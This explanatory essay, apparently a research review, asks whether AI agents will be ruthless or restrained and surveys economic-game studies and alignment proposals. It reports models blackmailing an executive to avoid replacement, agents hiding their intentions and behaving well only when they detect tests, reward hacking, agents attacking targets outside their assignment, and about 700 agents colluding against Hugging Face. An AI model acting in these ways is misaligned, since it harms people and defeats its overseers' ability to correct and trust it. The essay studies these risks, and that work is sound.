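The second step is less secure than it looks, because it relies on a guess about the state of the field. When a reader asked why there were only two processes, Byrnes replied that conventional programming could also do impressive things but would not lead to superintelligence. He added that if there were another promising approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. The guess is reasonable, but it does not rule out other approaches or mixtures of the two.

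To explain the third step, Byrnes asks us to imagine seeing a man queue for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, and would join only if they wanted some. Most people would also feel a slight pull to copy him, especially if they liked him. Pretraining works more directly than either, because a model that learns to predict what a person would write also learns to write it, without needing a desire to imitate anyone. Byrnes therefore thinks we can usually take a language model's kindness at face value, at least for now.

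Byrnes bases the fourth step on decades of experience with reinforcement learning. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an AI earned points by spinning its burning boat in circles instead of finishing the race. Byrnes argues that a powerful search turns mild goals into extreme ones. An agent rewarded when a person is happy might drug that person. An agent penalized for lying learns to avoid getting caught, as in the debt-collection example.

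The agent may also end up wanting something other than its reward. It chooses between plans using learned estimates of their value, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would feel rewarding, but the person has come to value other things and may even take medicine that blocks the drug's effects. This is good for the person, but a developer would be alarmed to find that an AI had learned to edit its own reward.

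Developers usually deal with such problems by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an AI is good enough at planning to see the developers' corrections as an obstacle. It might then hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it. Commercial success before that point would be weak evidence of how the AI would behave afterwards.

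### Why copying might not be enough

The fifth step matters most for today's companies, because a language model that could become superintelligent by imitating people might stay as decent as the people it imitates. Byrnes doubts that imitation can produce superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a comparable position invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying new training data, but he thinks today's models would not.

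His reason is that models learn what people know much better than how people come to know it. After reading the diaries of 1,000 students who spent a month on an advanced branch of mathematics, a model would know the subject and the usual misunderstandings. He doubts it could then invent a branch of mathematics that nobody had described. Notes would not solve the problem. If people who had never seen linear algebra each worked for an hour and left notes for the next person, nobody would have time to understand the ideas well enough to add to them.

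The models in the box would therefore have to keep updating themselves, and their mistakes would build up unless they had a test against reality to select which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks such a test would gradually turn them into agents that search for whatever passes it, and that the influence of human writing would fade.

Suppose, for illustration, that each round of learning replaces 5% of whatever shapes the model's behaviour. Pretraining would still account for about 60% of it after 10 rounds, but only about 0.6% after 100.

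Byrnes expects that language models will never get far beyond human knowledge and that some other kind of AI will. If developers did find a way to get language models there, he thinks it would be by adding the kind of search that makes them dangerous, and the result would be much the same. An AI that could invent whole new industries would be worth a fortune, so he expects companies to keep trying until one succeeds.

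### His reply to Silver and Sutton

Byrnes had already criticised the era of experience in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He asks what a very capable agent could do to maximise the rewards that Silver and Sutton describe:

- An agent that gets a reward for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a machine that shakes paint. It could also force its user to exercise on pain of death.
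- An agent that gets a reward for its user's Spanish marks in five years could steal money to hire tutors, or bribe the examiner.
- An agent that gets a reward for its user's satisfaction could threaten or manipulate the user into reporting that they were satisfied.

Silver suggested in a podcast that an agent that noticed people's distress would stop before it covered the world in paperclips. Byrnes answers that the agent could also raise its reward by suppressing the signs of distress. He thinks letting users adjust the mixture of rewards would not help if every available mixture was dangerous. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* adds that designers have to write reward functions in code and cannot simply say what they mean in English.

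These examples depend on the agent having a lot of power. A user whose fitness app threatened them would delete it, and the feedback Silver and Sutton propose could correct many ordinary mistakes. Byrnes objects that feedback works only while the agent cannot control the person who gives it. A short-term reward, such as fitness over the next hour, would give the agent less reason to seize control, but the agent would then lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

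Byrnes does not think the problem is impossible to solve. He thinks the human brain also works by reinforcement learning, yet most people are not ruthless, because evolution made friendship and approval rewarding in themselves. He is trying to work out how evolution did this so that developers could build something similar, but says he has no answer yet.

### What might preserve the restraint

Companies do not have to throw away what a model learned from people. Readers who commented on Byrnes's 2026 essay argued that reinforcement learning could build on a humane starting point. A person who takes up a new career interprets events through the values they already have, and often sets goals that fit them. A model might do the same. Developers could also keep adding *character training*, which teaches a model to act like an honest and considerate person.

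Including character training in every round would stop the influence of human values from fading completely. In the example where each round replaces 5% of what shapes the model, character training that made up a fifth of each round would account for almost 20% of the total after 100 rounds. Whether that is enough depends on what the other 80% rewards. A model that spends that time proving theorems may never have to choose between kindness and success, while one that spends it negotiating contracts will face that choice constantly.

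Byrnes suspects that people who expect continual learning to preserve a model's character have not worked out where the training signal would come from. They could fairly reply that he has not shown that a test of whether an idea works must also weaken the model's concern for people, since a scientist can be strict about evidence and still be kind to her students.

Rewards can also include approval from people or from other AI systems. One reader argued that really caring about others might be the easiest way to earn that approval. Someone who only pretended to care about their friends would have to keep track of two stories and would eventually slip up, and developers can watch an AI far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes thinks keeping track of two stories is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss both a television character and the actor, and that most people find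 lying exhausting because it upsets them.

This disagreement bears on whether occasional checks would stop the debt collector from threatening people. If the agent cannot tell when it is being watched, they would, because a £200 deduction makes threats unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 5%. If it can tell, it will be polite during every check and threaten people the rest of the time. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to be able to tell, and notes that language models already sometimes recognise tests.

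Tools that read an AI's internal workings could help developers find ruthless plans. But Byrnes warns that training the AI until the tools no longer detect such plans might only teach it to hide them.

Another answer to Byrnes is that AI systems have become much more capable without becoming generally ruthless, even though companies now use more reinforcement learning. He accepts their good behaviour as some evidence about today's language models, but not about the different kind of system he fears. Silver and Sutton are proposing to build something very like that system, so one frustrated reader was too harsh in complaining that Byrnes had invented a machine to worry about. Still, his view is hard to refute if every well-behaved system is treated as a different kind from the one he fears.

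In 2025 he thought reasoning models showed small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour, though he did not treat every failure as support for his view. He blamed the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 on a minor training problem, which he thought companies would soon fix without any new ideas.

The quantum circuits that Claude Mythos 5 designed this autumn are consistent with both sides of the argument. The model improved on earlier designs, so language models can do more than repeat what they have read. But it relied on an evaluator's scores to do so, which is closer to search than to copying. The task also gave it no opportunity to hurt anyone, so it did not test the model's restraint.

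### Training for one thing and getting another

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their book, that developers cannot choose an AI's goals because training favours whatever motive is easiest to produce and works at the time. Squirrels hoard nuts without needing to understand winter. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore a visible leak if researchers have silenced it.

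People like sugar for a similar reason. In our ancestors' environment, sweet food was usually nutritious, so a taste for it was a good stand-in for a desire to eat well. Once people could make sweets, sweetness was no longer a reliable sign of nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies have made the same mistake of relying on a stand-in, in this case one that rewards flattery. A user may press the thumbs-up button because an answer helped or because it was pleasant, so a model can learn to please people when its developers wanted it to help them.

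Byrnes worries about an agent that pursues its reward by any means, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want something strange that merely happened to accompany good results in training. It might destroy people as a side effect of getting what it wanted, without hating them. Adding human approval to the reward would not solve the problem, because the AI might learn to value some sign of approval that it could later produce without people.

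The example of human evolution also gives some reason for hope. Evolution selected people only for passing on their genes, yet they came to care about friendship, beauty and sometimes strangers. So the goals a system acquires can be better than the one it was trained for. But our ancestors lived among people they depended on, which made concern for others useful. An AI that learned mainly from markets or military simulations would have no such history, although one that began with human writing might inherit some of the values that history gave us.

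Developers, like breeders, can correct a bad proxy, but only if they find it while they can still change the system. They can see a preference for flattery in ordinary conversations, but a preference that matters only when an AI has great power might not show up until then.

### Human writing also teaches coercion

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that models learn threats and exploitation from human text as well as kindness. They draw on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people deal with one another in four basic ways: they share things within a group, obey or command within a hierarchy, take turns as equals, and trade at a price.

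They see blackmail as a combination of two of these. The blackmailer has the power to impose terms, as in a hierarchy, and sets a price for keeping quiet, as in a market. They place it on the same scale as debt traps, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts from monopolies. History and politics are full of such arrangements, so a model learns that people with power over others often use it. Training on human feedback makes the model less likely to act this way in ordinary conversation but doesn't remove what it has learned, so the coercive pattern can return when the stakes are high and one side has far more power.

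Their argument is conceptual and includes no new experiments, though they cite simulated tests in which models resorted to blackmail. They also don't mention that people who write about blackmail usually condemn it. A model trained on many crime novels has learned both how blackmail works and that decent characters refuse to do it. Experiments are needed to determine which lesson governs its behaviour under pressure.

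Sornette and colleagues also doubt that developers can train a model to be moral, because people disagree about morality and change their minds in emergencies. But a model can refrain from blackmail without a complete moral theory. Their own minimum standard, that morality should limit suffering, would rule out most blackmail.

Their point about scale is harder to answer. A person who would resort to blackmail in one dispute out of 10,000 will probably never do it. A model with the same tendency that handled a million disputes a day would do it about 100 times a day. And if people with absolute power often abuse it, a model that faithfully imitated people would be least reliable when it held such power, which is when its restraint would matter most. A company that kept its model human-like would still have to decide which people the model should resemble.

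### What researchers can test now

Nobody can safely test a superintelligence to find out whether it is ruthless, but some of the premises apply to existing systems. When a reader asked Byrnes what would change his mind, he named three results that would at least confuse him:

- He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning from a random start, and got a system that was not ruthless.
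- He would probably be confused if a model's written reasoning had become unrecognisable in any language and the model still was not ruthless.
- He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced answers that the original pretrained model would practically never have found.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's existing abilities more reliable or give it new ones. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts before this training and almost every time afterwards. Given 5,000 attempts, the original model has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once, so the training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If the original would need more attempts than any computer could make, the ability is new. If a model gained many new abilities this way and still treated people well, that would be evidence that restraint can survive self-teaching.

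Researchers could test this more directly by giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning, then putting them in situations where they would gain by cheating someone. If the copies with more of this training cheated more, that would support Byrnes's view that restraint fades, whereas equally good behaviour from all of them would support the view that a humane starting point lasts. Researchers should train some copies on mathematics and others on negotiation, because only negotiation rewards a model for becoming less kind.

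Researchers could also distinguish Byrnes's explanation from that of Sornette and colleagues by varying how much power a model has over a person while keeping the gain from coercion the same. A model that copies human habits should become more coercive as its power grows, while one that searches for the best result should respond only to the gain and the chance of getting caught.

The test without any pretraining is much harder. Researchers could train simple agents from scratch in a small simulated world where they can harm or help one another, but an agent that shares food there may have learned only that sharing is rewarded in that simulation. Testing a general-purpose system trained from scratch would be far more informative, but such a system would also be far closer to the kind Byrnes fears.

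In all these experiments, bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. If a model cheats when it appears to be unmonitored, that shows its restraint can fail, but good behaviour may only mean that the model detected the test.

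## How do today's AI agents treat people and one another?

Researchers can observe whether an AI agent helps others when doing so leaves it worse off, though they cannot look inside it to see whether it cares about them. The easiest way to test this is with an economic game, in which a model reads the rules, chooses a move and earns points. Researchers have now run many of these experiments. Staged conflicts and real incidents are closer to the harm people fear, but there is much less evidence from them.

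### Does reasoning make models selfish?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In one of the games, four players each decide whether to put their points into a common pool, which is doubled and shared equally among all four. A player who puts in 1 point gets back only half a point, while each of the other three gains half a point, so a selfish player would keep everything.

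Each model played this game once in each of 100 trials. All of these models are now old:

| Developer | Contributed without extended reasoning | Contributed with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes) | 99 | 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison alone can't show that reasoning caused the drop. But Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through the decision in 15 steps, and its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. Claude's small drop shows that reasoning doesn't always reduce contributions so much.

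Selfish reasoning also hurt the groups that relied on it. Over ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by benefiting from their contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven agents played 15 rounds and could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Each agent received 20 tokens a round to contribute or keep. Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. Its explanation in one round was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, although the prompt had not given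 it that goal. The researchers could afford only one run each for two of the reasoning models, so those results are less certain.

To keep order, the people in the earlier experiment handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Someone who cheats a group of these models therefore has less to fear.

By 2026, the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models had disappeared in at least one set of tests, because both behaved selfishly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas, games where everyone gains if all cooperate but each player does better by defecting. When the models played only once, they consistently defected, with or without reasoning. However, the paper describes them as "instructed with selfish goals", so some of the defection was obedience, and the result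 doesn't show what the models would have done with aims of their own choosing.

### Cooperation without kindness

The same models cooperated much more when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0.

Suppose the players sign a contract that requires anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points. If the other player cooperates, a player now gets 3 − 2 = 1 point by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets the 2 transferred points by cooperating but only 1 point by defecting, because the two transfers cancel out. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does.

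A mediator can achieve much the same result. Each player may hand its decision over to the mediator, which cooperates if both players hand theirs over and defects if only one does. A player can therefore hand over its decision without being exploited by a defector.

Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation in the experiments. Playing repeatedly with the same partner also helped, but cooperation fell sharply when partners kept changing, even though the agents could see each other's records. When the researchers simulated a population in which higher-earning models became more common, cooperation under these arrangements increased. The agents that earned the most here were often the ones that cooperated, which is some evidence that competition doesn't have to produce selfish agents.

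The models didn't have to care about one another for any of this to happen, and they mostly justified their choices by citing their own payoffs. Such agents could do business with people quite well as long as somebody could enforce the contract, but a person would have little protection from an agent strong enough to ignore it.

### What happens in the last round?

A player who cooperates only to keep a partner's goodwill has no reason to cooperate in the final round, when the partner can no longer respond. People cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. The models knew when each game would end.

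| Model | Overall cooperation | In round 10 | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 57% | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 0% | 77.5% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Under 3% | 2% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10. An agent that didn't care about its partner but understood the value of a good reputation would behave this way, and for the first nine rounds it would be hard to tell apart from a loyal partner.

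Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating in most final rounds, and its written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso thinks Claude may value cooperation for its own sake but can't rule out that it didn't think ahead. However, the model almost never cooperated with a partner who had just defected. GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its partner did.

I would not read much into the exact ranking. The leading models played only against simple fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the last move, and met each strategy once per game. Most of the smaller models also played against one another. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always copied its partner, so its overall score depended heavily on how many partners were cooperative. The paper also reports a total of 51,906 trials, although the two parts of the experiment add up to about 58,000.

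But these problems alone can't explain such large differences between models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57% over several versions. A company that replaced a model with its successor could therefore unknowingly get one that negotiates very differently. Greater capability did not consistently make models more or less cooperative, so the 2025 fear that smarter models would always be more selfish looks too simple.

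In Affonso's bargaining games, models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma still demanded about as large a share as the others. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, an October 2026 experiment in which groups of agents faced a shared risk, the results differed greatly depending on which models were grouped together.

### AI agents in an AI race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave seven models the same AI race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to people. (Both of them also worked on the new study.) In each round a player chose Safe development or the faster Unsafe kind, which increased a winner's risk of losing everything. The models played against copies of themselves in 30 races each. These were their average rates of Unsafe play in the first five rounds:

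| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

Three of the models were much more careful than people, and the Gemini models were more reckless. But only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback, so a careful model may just have been protecting its own prize. GPT-5-nano was the most cautious player here and the least cooperative in Affonso's games, which suggests that caution and cooperation are separate traits.

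People differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two, both of which began with the two players choosing Safe. If thousands of companies gave decisions like these to the same model, its caution or recklessness could spread through a whole industry.

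Its rival's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's next move, as it was for the human players. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was, and those of two Gemini models depended more on the stated risk. An agreement that rewards restraint with restraint might therefore work with some models but have little effect on others.

Pham and colleagues ran 30 races per model and call their findings exploratory. They also ran races with three to five players, in which GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 84% of the time. Having more rivals may have raised that rate, but the payoffs were also different.

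### Whoever writes the prompt shapes the conduct

The description of a game can matter as much as its payoffs. Pham and colleagues told the same race as several different stories to Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Depending on the story, it chose Unsafe between 0% and about 33% of the time. It could repeat the rules almost perfectly, but when asked to work out the current state of the race it was right only 37% of the time. Some of its apparently reckless or careful moves were probably just mistakes. (The researchers did not give the larger models this full test of understanding.)

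Describing the head of the player's company as bold or cautious had an even larger effect. In races with three to five players, when GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time with a very cautious executive and 63% with a bold one. Without a description of the executive, it took more risks when it was behind than when it was ahead, but describing the executive as bold reversed this.

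Claude 4.6 was just as easy to steer. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when the model was asked for aggressive strategies, those strategies never cooperated with one another, while its cooperative strategies did so 99% of the time. When it was asked for neither, its strategies always cooperated with one another. They were therefore cooperative by default, but a short instruction was enough to change that.

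Prompts can also make a model more forgiving. Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4, now a very old model, never cooperated again after a partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. When the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again.

An agent that follows instructions this closely may be well aligned with its user and still lack social restraint. Defecting in a game for points is harmless, so a better test is whether an agent will cheat someone when its user wants it to. Affonso cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents went along with dishonest requests 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for human agents. Guilt or concern for their reputation may have restrained the people, and an obedient AI agent could lack both.

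### Can a model predict kindness without being kind?

A language model may cooperate because it has learned that people usually do. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025) reports that suitably adjusted models could reproduce people's average behaviour across a range of games. Social scientists can use such models to try out an experiment before paying for participants. But a model can also give a generous answer by predicting what a typical person would do, just as a novelist can write a generous character without being generous.

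Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict what a partner would do and still fail to coordinate with it. They had it play a repeated game in which both players want to choose the same activity but each prefers a different one. The partner alternated between the two activities. By round 5 GPT-4 could predict the partner's next choice correctly, but it kept choosing its own favourite every time. This lost GPT-4 points too, so it was a mistake rather than a clever strategy. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate as well.

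They then tested this prompt with 195 people, who played against GPT-4 without being told whether their opponent was human. The prompt made people and GPT-4 better at choosing the same activity and slightly more likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. It also made more people think they were playing with another person. So the prompt improved how GPT-4 behaved toward people, perhaps without changing anything else about it.

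It may not matter to a customer who deals with an agent once whether the agent's politeness comes from concern or imitation. The difference would matter in situations that human writing rarely describes, where a model has no familiar example of decent behaviour to copy. Economic games are a poor test of this because researchers have published thousands of papers about them, and the models were probably trained on many of those papers.

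The games also show little about whether agents treat people differently from other agents. In their prompts, Akata and colleagues and Affonso refer only to "another player". A model could be fair to players it believed were AIs and exploit people, or do the opposite, and these experiments would not show it. Researchers could test this by running the same game twice and changing only what they tell the model about its partner.

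### When an agent's goal conflicts with someone's interests

In a staged conflict, an agent can lose more than points and can win in more harmful ways. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models, all now old, from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the agent discovered that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Nobody told it to use this information. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs.

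The experimenters deliberately left the agents few other ways to avoid being replaced, so those figures don't predict how often a model would blackmail someone in a real workplace. But they do show that models trained to be helpful and harmless could threaten a person to achieve a goal. The scenario also resembles the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on such stories might have continued this one in the expected way. If so, the results would overstate the risk in real use.

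Awareness of being tested can have the opposite effect. In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, so they may not explain the whole gap.

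Suppose a newer model recognises nine tests out of ten, and blackmails someone in 5% of the tests it recognises and 50% of those it takes to be real. Testers would record blackmail in 9.5% of all runs and might conclude that the developer had nearly solved the problem. But in real use, the rate could be 50% if the model never suspected a test. A developer that reports improvement on a staged conflict therefore also needs to show that the model found the new version of the conflict as convincing as the old one.

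Later models can still go beyond their instructions. The Next Web reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only completed attacks, so Astra may have been more willing to attack or only better at finishing what it started. Counting failed attempts as well would help distinguish these explanations.

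### What agents did outside the game

In the institute's tests, an agent also pressured a real software maintainer, someone who looks after programs that others use. Unlike a simulated executive, the maintainer could be hurt. Restraint would have meant considering the maintainer's interests as well as the task, and the agent evidently gave them too little weight. One case is not enough to tell whether it misunderstood the limits of its assignment or understood them and went ahead.

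The attack on Hugging Face in July was much larger. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found that they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

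The agents were seeking information and apparently did not mean to hurt anyone. A company with no part in the test happened to be in the way. They therefore seem non-social rather than hostile. A model that scores well on cooperation in a game might also work well with other agents without being any safer for people.

About 500 agents did not join in. Some may have refused on principle, but others may have been busy with something else or never received the relevant messages. The 700 that did join in don't count as 700 independent pieces of evidence, because the agents were in contact and could influence one another. If a few persuasive messages drew in most of the others, the incident is better evidence of how bad ideas spread among agents than of what each would have done alone.

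Researchers also can't tell from reported incidents how often agents cause harm. Newspapers cover the agent that breaks into a company, not the millions of tasks in which an agent books a table or corrects a spreadsheet without harming anyone. To work out how dangerous agents are, researchers would need to know how often agents had both the opportunity and a reason to harm someone, and how often they held back. No public count of this exists for the 2026 incidents.

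Even a model that never fails in testing could do a lot of harm when its agents do a large amount of work. If a model behaves well in all of 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that faced the same situation 10,000 times a day would misbehave about 300 times. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and without the model detecting that any of them was a test.

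## Can concern for people be built into an AI system?

Testing can show that an agent lacks restraint but can't instill it. Several researchers have proposed ways to give AI systems some concern for people, so that a capable agent would restrain itself even when nobody could punish it. Hinton's proposal is little more than an analogy, while others have already retrained language models.

### Mothers and babies

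Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants AI companies to give their models "maternal instincts". He proposed this at a conference in August 2025 and has repeated it since. According to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), Hinton expects any smart agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so he thinks people should stop trying to dominate AI. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

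An AI that cared about people would also have a reason to keep caring. A loving mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child, because she can foresee what would happen to the child. Hinton expects most AI "mothers" to keep their maternal instinct for the same reason. This partly answers the worry that an AI able to rewrite itself would delete its concern for people, but he expects it only of most AIs, and a single powerful exception could do serious harm.

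The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that machines lack the bodily basis of care. Hormones such as oxytocin help human mothers bond with their babies, and a computer has no hormones. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could love anyone, but Hinton's proposal may not need love. An agent that reliably took people's welfare into account would be safer whether or not it felt anything. The harder problem is building such an agent without a body, and the maternal analogy doesn't show how to do that.

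Even a real mother's care is an awkward model for how an AI should treat people. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. Parents regularly override their children's wishes, often rightly. An AI that treated adults this way might keep them safe and healthy while refusing to let them take a dangerous job or switch the AI off.

Parents also favor their own children. A mother who would die for her child may do very little for a stranger's, so an AI that saw only its company's customers as its children would leave everyone else unprotected. Some parents neglect or abuse even their own children. *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI*, an essay by a father, suggests that evolution has solved the alignment problem for parents and children but notes that the solution sometimes fails.

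### Guardrails inside the planner

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, replied that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own, which he calls objective-driven AI. In his design, the system uses a model of the world to predict the result of each possible plan. It assigns penalties to each result and carries out the plan with the lowest total. Some penalties come from the task, and others come from guardrails that the designers fix permanently, including submission to humans and empathy.

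A kitchen robot might be able to finish dinner in 10 minutes by carrying a knife past a child, or in 12 minutes by going around. If it loses 1 point for each minute and 1,000 points for injuring the child, it should take the longer route whenever it estimates the risk of injury on the shorter one at more than 0.2%. Avoiding harm is then one of the robot's goals, so greater intelligence should make it better at avoiding harm. But if the true risk is 5% and the robot estimates 0.1%, it will carry the knife past the child.

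The design is most convincing for dangers that a sensor can measure, such as the distance between a blade and a hand. Empathy is much harder to turn into a number, and a planner could game a penalty for unhappy faces much as an agent could game a reward for happy ones. The guardrails can also conflict. If a man asks for help in cheating his sister, the system cannot follow both the submission guardrail, by helping him, and the empathy guardrail, by refusing, so the designers have to decide in advance which takes priority.

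### Copying human social drives

Steven Byrnes, who expects self-taught systems to be ruthless by default, has spent years studying how evolution made empathy rewarding for people. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view of the brain as two interacting subsystems. The learning subsystem picks up almost everything from experience, guided by goals and reward signals from a mostly hardwired steering subsystem. In an AI built the same way, programmers would write the steering subsystem.

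Developers could attempt this in two ways. For a *controlled* system, they would choose a goal, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to give the system exactly that goal. For a *social-instinct* system, they would copy the drives that lead people to care about one another and let the system form its own goals through experience. Their confidence would come from understanding how it formed those goals. Byrnes wants researchers to explore both, but is more hopeful about social instincts because there is no example of a controlled system in nature.

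A kind upbringing would not be enough to make an AI system care about people if it lacked the right drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees affectionately, and some of those animals have maimed the people who raised them.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes four of the drives he thinks matter most in people. He would leave two of them out of an AI:

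| Drive | What a person finds rewarding | Include it in an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend is happy | Yes |
| Approval | A friend thinks well of them | Yes |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy is suffering | No |
| Provocation | They have upset an enemy | No |

Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a powerful agent. An agent that wanted only for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin. The desire for approval should work against this, because people who want others to think well of them learn to respect others' wishes and take pride in following norms. If sympathy were too strong, it would overwhelm the desire for approval, and if it were too weak, it would have no effect. Byrnes hopes there is a workable strength in between, but doesn't know what it is.

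The desire for approval might also fail to restrain an agent once it is too powerful to fear getting caught, and an agent that craved admiration could brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes argues both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist replies that people sometimes care how a cartoon character would judge them, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes concludes that pride in one's own virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that designers would not get this automatically.

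The drives must also apply to the right beings. An AI that classed people with bacteria would ignore human suffering, and one that sympathised with teddy bears might give them resources that people needed.

Removing an AI's nasty drives could damage its good ones. Byrnes has suggested that a sense of fairness may develop from the same innate reactions as jealousy. A girl who gets a smaller slice of cake than her brother objects on her own behalf, and may learn from this to object when somebody else gets less. An AI that had never minded getting less might not see why anyone else should mind. Spite may be easier to leave out, since sympathy for the victims is reason enough to stop a bully. But if the AI understands other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, leaving out any major emotion could interfere with its empathy.

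The most basic problem is that nobody knows how to write these drives as a reward function. To reward sympathy, the code has to detect when the AI is thinking about a sad person. The AI's concepts are patterns of numbers without labels, so its concept of sadness could be anywhere among them. Existing software that recognises faces and speech would help with finding people, but finding the AI's ideas about their feelings would require much better tools for reading its internal workings. The patterns might also change as the AI continued to learn.

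So far the programme has produced a theory of human drives and a careful list of ways the approach could fail, but no working system. Byrnes prefers a version in which the AI takes pride in discovering the truth and telling people about it, even when they don't want to hear it. He expects this plan to fail too, but thinks the other plans are worse.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has a real opportunity to go rogue. A developer could then aim for the easier target of a system that refuses to seize power, without giving it sympathy or pride. But the developer would still need to know that the refusal would hold in situations too dangerous to test.

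### Giving an AI something to lose

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks an AI needs a sense of its own vulnerability before it can have real empathy. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes a design that Damasio and Kingson Man published in 2019. The AI would treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good actions would steady it.

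Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, a paper Damasio co-wrote, argue that care could grow out of vulnerability:

1. An agent that can be damaged or destroyed has to keep itself going.
2. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it needs *empowerment*, meaning the ability to bring about many different outcomes.
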